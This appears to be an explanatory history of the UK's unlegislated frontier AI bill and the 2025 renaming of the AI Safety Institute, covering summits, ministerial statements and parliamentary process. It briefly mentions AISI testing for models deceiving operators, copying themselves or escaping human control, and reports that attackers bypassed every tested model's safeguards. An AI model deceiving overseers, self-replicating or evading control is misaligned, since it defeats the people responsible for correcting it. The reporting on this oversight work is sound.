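# The United Kingdom's delayed frontier AI bill and the renaming of its AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

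## Before the pledge: voluntary testing and no AI law, 2023 to mid-2024

The British Labour Party promised a frontier AI bill in 2024, but the government had still not published its text by early December 2026. The bill would put legal duties on the handful of companies, most of them American, that build the most capable AI models. Without it, the United Kingdom relies on AISI, a government institute that tests models when their makers agree to share them. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government opened AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sunak's government also hosted the first international summit on AI safety and chose not to legislate.

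### Frontier AI and the case for testing it

"Frontier AI" means general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or beat the most advanced models of the day, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one a few years later. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union adopted roughly this definition at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories worried most about cyber security and biotechnology. They also accepted that the most significant capabilities of such models could lead to catastrophic harm, intended or not.

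A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the government should test models itself. He said that developers do not always know what their own models can do, and that they were the only people testing them, while racing each other to build the best model first. He did not want them "marking their own homework", and he argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. One reason to accept this last point is that a tester may need knowledge that states keep secret to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would actually work.

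Sunak then used the same ignorance as a reason to delay legislation. Britain would not "rush to regulate", he said, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), called this overly bleak, since researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and how to reduce its risks. His objection is strong for biased hiring software but weaker for frontier models, whose capabilities developers could not list in advance. Even for frontier models, though, Sunak's argument has a gap, because a law can require developers to hand over a model for testing before anyone knows what the tests will find, and the testing would provide some of the missing knowledge.

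### Five principles and no statute

The government had settled on its general approach to AI before the summit. In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). White papers set out government policy, often ahead of a bill. This one gave five principles to existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. The principles, in shortened form, were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a route to challenge decisions. Each regulator would apply them in its own field, and there would be no new AI regulator.

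The principles would also have no basis in an Act of Parliament at first. Ministers expected to add a modest legal duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. They would drop that plan if monitoring showed that the system worked without the duty.

The reasoning was that rules should apply to how AI is used, because risk depends on use. A chatbot that summarises an article poses a different danger from the same chatbot giving medical advice. This idea lasted beyond the government that adopted it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an April 2026 answer in which Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, still held that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

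The government did not legislate for the modest duty either. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 13 December, the committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, how a one-clause bill creating the duty could possibly stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone, and that a broader bill had to wait until the government understood the risks. But she said more than once that every country would have to legislate eventually.

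### What AISI could and could not do

The government built expertise instead of passing an AI law. In April 2023 ministers announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces its quick changes of name, from Foundation Model Taskforce to Frontier AI Taskforce to AI Safety Institute. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

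AISI's main job was evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how easily people can get round its safeguards. Testers might run automated attacks on a whole system, attack it by hand, or examine one safeguard closely. The early priorities included the risk that models would help criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, and the strength of safeguards. AISI would also look for signs of possible loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive a human operator or copy itself. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the oversight of the people responsible for it. The institute would also do its own safety research and share findings with other governments, companies and the public when it was safe to do so.

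The same paper also sets out AISI's limits. AISI was not a regulator. It would not certify any model as safe, partly because no available test could justify doing so, and it would take no responsibility for release decisions. It relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Companies had promised the taskforce "priority access", and the department would "seek" the same for the institute. AISI had no power to demand a model or stop a launch, so if it found something dangerous, it would talk to the developer and alert the rest of government.

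At Bletchley the government sought firmer commitments. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, which did not include China, met leading AI companies to discuss testing models before their public release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the result a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release. The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Those present, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after deployment. The text does not commit any company to giving AISI a particular model by a particular date. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported the next day that it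 was unclear which models would be tested, or when.

### The door left open in February 2024

Three months later, ministers conceded that developers of the most capable general-purpose models had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the field, although their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks. They did so in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to the consultation on the white paper.

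They illustrated the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model, and the tool discriminates against applicants because the model was trained on biased data. The law commonly holds the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, may hold the supplier liable, but the foreign company is hard to hold liable. Regulating AI by its use inherently leaves this gap, because a general-purpose model has no single use and its developer therefore has no obvious regulator.

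The response also outlined possible binding rules, which would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. Ministers suggested identifying these systems by combining thresholds for the computing power used to train a model with tests of its capabilities, and they wanted to update the thresholds as the technology changed. Possible duties included risk management, corporate governance and disclosure about training data.

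But ministers attached conditions. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and ministers would need to have targeted measures that could do better. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Finally, they would need to believe that a law could reduce the danger significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

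Each condition is reasonable on its own, but together they set a high bar. The response attached no number or date to any of them, so ministers alone would judge whether they had been met. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that May, asked the government to specify the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a level of model performance or computing power. It also asked the next government to report to Parliament every quarter on whether developments had met those criteria.

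### Missing models and the Seoul commitments

Doubts about the voluntary commitments arose almost at once. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, but that three other leading developers, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had not. Computer Weekly also covered the story in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and asked the department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

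This is one outlet's reporting, and the committee qualified it with "if true". The government could easily have rebutted it by naming the models, but Donelan did not do so when MPs asked in the Commons in April, and the committee still had no answer when it finished its report in late May. By then AISI had published evaluations of five models, all already public. The committee asked ministers to name any developer that had refused access and to give its reasons. It thought a refusal would break the agreement reported from Bletchley, though a company could have argued from the text's wording that it had never promised access to any particular model.

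At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed more definite commitments. AGORA's archive of AI governance documents has the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

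That improves on Bletchley, because there is a deadline and a document that outsiders can check. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds. They agreed to take advice on them, as appropriate, from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that is the United States. The British government co-hosted the summit but gained no special standing over the companies it most wanted to test. Even supporters treated the deal as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed it in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

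Sunak called a general election on 22 May, the day the Seoul summit closed. The Financial Times had reported in April that officials were starting to draft legislation on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but the government published none before Parliament dissolved. Labour won the election on a manifesto that promised legally binding rules for frontier AI developers.

### How a promise becomes law

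A manifesto has no legal force. Its main constitutional effect is on the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, which by convention does not reject at second reading a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. After an election, the responsible department turns the promise into a policy and usually consults on it; the consultation on the 2023 white paper ran for 12 weeks. Sometimes ministers publish a draft bill for a committee to examine early. Meanwhile, the department competes with the others for a place in the government's programme, and a cabinet committee decides which of them get one.

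The result appears in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the King reads out at the opening of a parliamentary session. The speech lists the bills the government plans for that session. Sessions often last about a year, though some run much longer.

A bill then goes through a fixed series of stages. First reading is a formality that puts the bill before Parliament. At second reading members debate its general purpose. In committee they go through it clause by clause. At report stage the whole House can amend it again, and third reading is that House's final vote on the bill as a whole. The other House repeats the process, and the two exchange amendments until they agree on one text. Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, turns the bill into an Act.

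Even then the duties may not take effect, because many Acts leave the detail to secondary legislation, which is regulations that ministers make under powers in the Act. Parliament can approve or reject these regulations but can almost never amend them. The moving thresholds that ministers described in February 2024 would suit secondary legislation, since a computing-power figure written into an Act could be out of date within a year or two.

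A bill missing from the King's Speech usually waits for the next session. The government controls most of the time in the Commons and has already divided it among the bills it announced, so adding another would take drafters and debating days from other work. No rule forbids this. The speech by custom ends by saying that other measures will follow, and in an emergency Parliament can pass a bill in days. But Donelan followed the usual practice in December 2023, when she told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there would be no AI bill that session because the King's Speech had not included one. She said passing a law took about a year on average. The committee had warned in August 2023 that if ministers did not introduce a bill in that session, no AI law was likely before late 2025.

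### What counts as political will

Sunak told the Bletchley summit that its achievements showed "the political will and the capability to control this technology". Politicians like to talk about "political will", and so do their critics, who tend to use the phrase circularly, blaming a law's failure on a lack of political will and then citing the failure as proof of that lack.

*Defining Political Will* (Lori Ann Post, Amber Raile and Eric Raile, 2010) tries to define the term in a way that can be checked. It defines political will as the extent of committed support among key decision-makers for a particular policy solution to a particular problem, and breaks this into four components. The paper is about policy-making in general, but there is evidence of each component at Westminster.

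| Component | Signs to look for with a British bill |
|---|---|
| Enough decision-makers | Backing from the prime minister, the Treasury and other departments as well as the technology secretary |
| A shared understanding of a particular problem on the formal agenda | Official papers that describe the same risk in the same terms; a consultation; a place in the King's Speech |
| Commitment to support a solution | Money, parliamentary time, deadlines that ministers keep, and a cost that they accept, such as a quarrel with the companies or with an ally |
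| A solution that they agree could work | Published text setting out who must do what, and what happens if they do not |

Some of these signs are much easier for a government to give than others. A speech takes almost no effort. Funding a research institute is a real commitment, but few people object to it. Publishing a clause is harder because it gives every opponent something definite to attack, and giving a bill parliamentary time always leaves less for other bills.

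The Sunak government showed a fair amount of political will to test frontier models. It named the problem, paid for the institute and put diplomatic effort into two summits. It showed much less will to legislate. It supplied no text and no parliamentary time, and there is little sign that it risked a serious dispute with any developer over access. This record does not show which part of political will was missing, and the same problem arises in judging any later government. Ministers can agree about a danger but disagree about the remedy, or agree about both but lose their place in the legislative programme to another department's bill.

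## Labour's 2024 promise to bind frontier AI companies by law

Labour first promised to legislate while in opposition, on the evening the Bletchley summit closed. Peter Kyle, the party's technology spokesman, complained on 2 November 2023 that Sunak had warned of risks to national security and then refused to hurry. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) described a plan that would require companies to report before training models above a certain level of capability and to run safety tests with independent oversight. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* also listed tough information security among the requirements.

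Kyle proposed nothing this strict once he was in office. If developers had to report a model before training it, officials would know about it long before its release. Independent oversight would let someone other than the developer judge the quality of the tests.

In February 2024 Labour said it would also make companies share their test results with officials. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* contrasted this with the Bletchley agreement, under which companies had only agreed to cooperate on testing. On 21 February Kyle told Michelle Donelan in the Commons that the United States and the EU had already made reporting on frontier AI mandatory, and asked why she was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

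By June, Kyle was also offering reassurance. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reported his speech to entrepreneurs and investors at London Tech Week on 12 June, three weeks before the election. "We would legislate to require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data," he said, and Labour would put AISI on a statutory footing. But he also said that Labour did not want to disrupt the voluntary code and would only turn its existing standards into law, so that new entrants to the market would have to meet them too. These two promises do not quite fit together, because a law requiring companies to give AISI their safety data would go further than the code. Neither the Bletchley text nor the Seoul commitments obliged any company to do so.

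Labour published its manifesto the next day. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, in a sentence that Computer Weekly quoted in full. The sentence does not mention testing, test results or AISI, and a government could keep the promise of regulation with either a strong law or a very weak one. Labour had also not confirmed which companies it meant, as the law firm Akin noted in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024).

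### The King's Speech of July 2024

On 16 July, UKTN's *AI bill expected in Starmer's first King's Speech in shift from Sunak* (2024) cited a Financial Times report that Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, would use the next day's King's Speech to announce an AI bill focused on large language models. The Cabinet Office declined to comment.

The King's speech on 17 July was vaguer, saying the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Elsewhere in the speech he used firmer words, such as "will legislate" and "a Bill will be introduced". The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names bills in square brackets after many of the pledges, but not after the AI sentence, which comes at the end of a short paragraph on employment rights. The missing name is not conclusive evidence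 of a weaker commitment, because a firm pledge to restrict junk food advertising has none either.

The formal list of bills for the session included none about AI. On 18 July Lucy Powell, the minister in charge of government business in the Commons, named 35 bills in *2024 Statement on the Government's Legislative Programme* (Powell, 2024). Ministers added a clause on AI agents to one of them, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, two years later. Her list left out draft bills, but none of those the King had named concerned AI. The law firm DAC Beachcroft also searched the 104 pages of official briefing notes and found two references to AI, neither of which suggested a specific bill (*The King's Speech some surprising implications for Data Privacy and Cyber*).

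It is unclear why the press reports were wrong. The LessWrong forum post *The new UK government's stance on AI safety* mentions widespread rumours that a bill was ready. Ministers may have dropped a bill late, or reporters may have mistaken an early idea for a settled plan.

Kyle, by then technology secretary, gave more detail in a written statement on 26 July, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024). He said the government intended to legislate, and that the law would give AISI a statutory footing and a "permanent remit". It would apply to a small number of developers, focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and create no new rules for people who use AI. A consultation would follow "shortly".

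Most of the statement was about a plan to grow the economy through AI. Kyle announced that the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford would lead the plan, with a September deadline and a new unit in the department. He announced nothing comparable for the legislation. This is only one statement, but staff and deadlines are better evidence of commitment than an intention to legislate.

### A bill "in the next year"

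On 6 November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that Britain would legislate on AI risks in the next year. Reports of the speech differ on the timetable. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduces part of the newspaper's account, in which Kyle said he would present the bill to MPs in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor wrote "the current parliamentary session", a much shorter period. Linklaters' *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety* gives 2025 as the year in which ministers were expected to table the bill.

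The consultation had to come first, and it had not begun. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords on 21 November that the government "will be launching an extensive consultation". His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In January 2025 ministers again told MPs that they would publish the consultation shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. With 12 weeks for the consultation and about a year for Parliament, Kyle could still have introduced a bill in 2025, but it could hardly have become law by the end of that year.

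### What ministers said the bill would do

Kyle gave his fullest account of the bill on 3 December 2024, when the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked him for its key components (transcript in Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He said it would make the existing voluntary code legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that works at a distance from ministers.

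Kyle said of the code, "I am merely putting it on to a statutory footing," and repeated that he would not disturb the level of regulation the industry was used to. The next day, the news service MLex reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) that developers would face no tougher conditions on safety testing. Kyle argued for legislating on grounds of accountability, saying he did not think any politician could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies.

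He wanted to protect AISI from politicians, himself included, and to have Parliament write its long-term objectives into law. That would make AISI harder to close or redirect. It would not necessarily give AISI any power over companies, because Parliament can create a permanent, independent body that still relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Other statements suggest that ministers had something like this in mind. When peers asked Vallance about mandatory safety testing, he said that the voluntary model, in which companies want to come to AISI, "is the correct one". In the same speech he promised binding requirements on the companies. He may have meant that the law would require them to manage their risks but keep testing by AISI voluntary. The government's reply to the May 2024 report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee fits this reading. In the reply,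 which the committee published on 10 January 2025 and the law firm Wiggin quoted, the government said the legislation would strengthen AISI's "role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". The LessWrong post noted that the promise to make companies hand over their test results had not appeared in Kyle's rhetoric or in government policy since he proposed it in opposition.

Several later claims about the bill have no basis in these statements. Taylor Wessing's *New UK government, new AI legislation* (2024) repeats suggestions that the law might also cover the public sector. RPC's *The UK's new AI Bill* tells clients to expect principles for any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, although Kyle had ruled out new rules for users in July. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is sounder because it describes the same two parts of the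 bill that Kyle gave MPs, though it takes them from media reports.

Ministers left most of the working parts of the law undecided, at least in public:

- **Which models it would cover.** They gave no figure for computing power and no test of capability. In January 2025 they still planned to consult on how the law would capture the most powerful models, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*.
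- **Which promises would become law.** After the December hearing Kyle corrected "the voluntary code" to the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. These are several texts, and they differ in how definite they are.
- **What AISI could demand.** No minister spelled out a right to see a model before release.
- **Who would enforce the law, and with what penalties.** Kyle mentioned neither fines nor a regulator.
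- **Whether anyone could stop a release.** No minister promised such a power.

The second gap is larger than it appears because the Bletchley text was too vague for anyone to breach. To make it binding, drafters would have to specify who must show which model to whom, and by when. Those would be new obligations, despite what Kyle told the industry.

### One model release under each system

Suppose a California company that signed the Seoul commitments has finished a new model and plans to offer it to British customers next month.

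Under the voluntary system, no AI law requires the company to tell anyone in Britain about the model. General laws still apply, such as data protection law if the company processes personal data. The company also made promises at Seoul about a safety framework and risk thresholds, but no British law enforces them.

AISI can ask to test a company's model before release, and the company can agree, offer a few days with an unfinished version, or decline. This voluntary arrangement can work well. Vallance told the Lords that AISI had access to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before and after release, and had just shared a detailed report on its pre-release testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

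If the company declined, it could still launch on schedule, and AISI could test the public version like anyone else. Ministers could embarrass the company by naming it, but they had shown no wish to. When MPs asked which models AISI had been unable to examine, the government replied in January 2025 that many details of AISI's work with developers were commercially sensitive, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The public might therefore never learn that the company had refused.

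The promised law might not cover this model, since Kyle wanted to regulate future systems and this one may be only slightly better than the last. If it did, the company would break the law by publishing no safety framework, or by releasing a model it knew to be over its own threshold. But the company would still choose that threshold, because Kyle had promised not to change the commitments. A careless company could therefore set a high threshold and comply easily.

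AISI's position depends on the bill's wording, which has not been made public. If Parliament copied the summit texts into law, companies could still refuse AISI access. If Kyle revived his promise of June 2024, companies would have to hand over their safety data. AISI could then check their results for gaps, but it would need a right of access to the models themselves to test whether the safeguards withstand attack.

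The company's refusal would matter only if the law required what AISI had asked for. Even then, someone would need the power to fine the company or take it to court, and Kyle did not say who would have it. The closest thing to a power to stop the launch is the Seoul promise not to deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. If that promise became law, a court might be able to block a release, but the company would supply most of the evidence on whether the model exceeded those thresholds. Because the company is American, it could also respond to any serious demand by not launching the model in Britain, which would be awkward for ministers who wanted British firms to adopt AI quickly.

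The promised law would make the most difference to a company that had never signed the voluntary commitments. Under the voluntary system, such a company has no obligations to AISI and breaks no promise if it publishes no framework. Even a bill that adds no new standards would improve on this by giving the company the same duties as the signatories and preventing any of them from quietly dropping their commitments when these became inconvenient.

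### How people received the narrow design

Some in the industry welcomed the delay. Coulter (2024), in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, quoted Nathan Benaich, whose firm Air Street Capital invests in AI companies. He thought AI labs would be "breathing a sigh of relief" that the government had not rushed to regulate frontier models, and he wanted ministers to change Britain's cautious approach only with great care. Vallance, however, told peers that leaders in the field had said at the government's investment summit that some guidelines were important, and that companies did not have enough certainty to proceed.

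Kyle worked hard to reassure the companies. According to Computing, he told technology firms that he would not let the legislation become a "Christmas tree bill", one that MPs load with unrelated extras. In his December evidence he addressed the sector directly and repeated that he was not disrupting the existing arrangements. This may have been sensible politics, since AISI still depended on the companies' goodwill for access. But it also meant that by the end of 2024 he had not tested whether the government was willing to quarrel with them.

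Campaigners mostly supported the idea but worried about the pace. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, welcomed the King's Speech pledge. She urged ministers to keep up momentum and introduce a bill as soon as practicable (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). The Centre for European Reform's *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large* (2024) backed the duty to share test results with AISI. It also advised Britain to follow the EU in defining which general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose special risks, which would have filled one of the gaps in Kyle's plan.

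Others thought the bill had the wrong target. Adam Leon Smith, an AI expert at BCS, the professional body for computing, said in Penketh's *BCS experts give their reaction to the King's Speech* that most IT experts were less worried about AI being too powerful than about missing guardrails. In December, Gardner told Kyle she feared that nobody was paying enough attention to AI systems once they were in use, especially in healthcare, where one regulator approves a product and another inspects the hospital that uses it. Kyle replied that AISI should focus entirely on safety before deployment and leave the rest to existing regulators. But two weeks earlier, Vallance had told the Lords that testing after deployment was one of AISI's achievements.

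The Conservatives had little to attack, because Kyle praised Sunak for founding AISI and proposed to keep the commitments Sunak had negotiated. In the November debate, Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's minister for AI, raised the danger of development moving offshore and the need for international standards, and Vallance said he completely agreed. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, and Lord Griffiths, a Labour peer, asked harder questions about the threat to human existence. Vallance answered that experts hotly debated it, and quoted the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton on opposite sides. He did not say which of them the government believed, or which danger the bill was meant to prevent.

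## February 2025: the Safety Institute becomes the Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He was more specific about the dangers of AI this time, citing weapons, cyber-attacks, crime and the loss of human control over AI systems. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and the timing started an argument about whom the new name was for.

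### The Paris summit

The weekend before the summit, Kyle was still promising a law. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduces a report in The Times that he was confident Donald Trump would not oppose legislation requiring the top AI labs to submit their models for testing before release. If The Times paraphrased him accurately, the bill would have given AISI a right to see models before the public does, which ministers had not spelled out in 2024.

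The AI Action Summit opened on Monday 10 February. Its agenda was much broader than those of the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, covering jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries as well as dangerous capabilities.

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit on the Tuesday that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he recalled as "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said America would not accept this. He also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias and that his government would not let anyone turn American AI into a censorship tool.

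Vance said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", and he promised to stop hostile states from stealing American AI or gaining capabilities that threatened other countries. A government that wanted to keep testing models without annoying Washington could fairly easily conclude that it should talk about security.

The AI Action Summit (2025) listed 58 countries as signatories of its declaration, including France, China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. Britain and the United States did not sign.

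In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the summit.

Both objections have some basis. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reaffirms plans for a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel without explaining what either would do. It names no danger in cyber security or biotechnology, the two fields that had most worried the signatories at Bletchley, and its short paragraph on safety is mainly praise for the earlier summits. But an opening note limits the statement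 to civil uses of AI and describes this as the approach of previous summits. Britain had hosted one of those and co-hosted the other, so the omission of military AI can hardly have surprised its negotiators.

The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. A spokesperson told the BBC that the decision was about "our own national interest". Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

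### The announcement in Munich

News of the renaming leaked on the Thursday, when Axios (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was about to drop "safety" from the institute's name. The report also included a statement from Kyle that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress".

Kyle made the announcement the next day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, including on how to prevent abusers from using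 AI to make sexual images of children. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

The government also said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", yet Kyle said in the same release that AISI's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if AISI had never focused on bias, but its founders had planned for it to test for bias.

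Kyle dwelt on loss of control in Munich, although the press release does not mention it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". He told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

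Kyle also reported that attackers could bypass the safeguards of every model AISI had tested, but he assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". That promise was consistent with the law he had described to The Times, because no minister had proposed giving AISI the power to block releases.

Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, defended the new name in a written statement to Parliament. On the same day Kyle (2025) made much the same case in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He did not mention the frontier AI bill or AISI's statutory footing in either text, or in Munich. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, had called statutory footing "a critical step" towards the power and independence that AISI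 needed.

This omission proves little in a speech about the renaming. It is more surprising in a letter to a committee that had been asking about AI legislation since 2023. The press soon reported that ministers were delaying the bill to suit the US government.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which Kyle and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had signed on 13 February. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They would also look at uses in science, the supply chain for advanced AI, and support for start-ups. Anthropic would share data on how people use its models at work and continue its research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI.

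The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force. It specifies no sum of money and leaves the government free to choose other suppliers. It later led the department to select Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, with job-seekers as its first users. In July 2025 the government published a similar agreement with OpenAI.

Kyle's department now wanted Anthropic's help with public services, ran the institute that tested the company's models, and was preparing a law to bind the company. The memorandum does not make the testing depend on the commercial work, but officials who hope to put a company's product on GOV.UK have one more reason to avoid a quarrel with it. Khlaaf (2025) raised a related worry on behalf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. Writing about AISI's new links with defence, she warned against superficial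 scrutiny "under the banner of security" that would clear AI systems before they were ready, and she wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

### AISI's mission before and after

Readers can use AISI's published descriptions of itself to check Kyle's claim that its work would not change. The table compares the founding paper, Ilott and Leung's account from shortly before the renaming, and a later page on the AI Security Institute's website.

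| Date | Mission | Areas of work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" | Misuse, including weapons, cyber-crime and disinformation; effects on society, including bias, discrimination, privacy and manipulation; safeguards; loss of control |
| November 2024 | "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems" | Cyber-attacks; chemical and biological misuse; autonomous agents; safeguards; effects on society |
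| After the renaming | "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" | Examples given: cyber misuse; safeguards; alignment; control; autonomy; human influence; societal resilience |

The institute's stated mission changed most before Kyle renamed it. By late 2024, AISI already described its job as informing governments and had dropped the word "humanity". The later wording replaced "safety" with "risks", which is hardly narrower.

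The list of subjects changed more. Loss of control was one of four priorities in 2023, and three of the seven later examples deal with it: alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), control of systems that do not, and autonomy (including a model's ability to copy itself). Manipulation remains, under the heading of human influence, but bias and discrimination no longer appear. The later page dates from some time after the renaming and gives only examples, so some of the differences may come from the institute's ordinary growth.

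AISI also edited its website at once. According to Politico, as quoted in Transformer, it had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models, and had dropped references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. It had also replaced "public accountability" as a reason with keeping the public "safe and secure". Researchers studying societal impacts might test whether a model treats women worse than men, whereas those studying resilience look at how well a hospital or power network copes when AI goes wrong.

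### A message to Washington?

Several journalists connected the new name with Trump. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described Britain as reshaping its strategy to align better with the United States. Meyer wrote in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) that the change seemed part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, told readers to see the change primarily as an attempt to "suck up to Trump".

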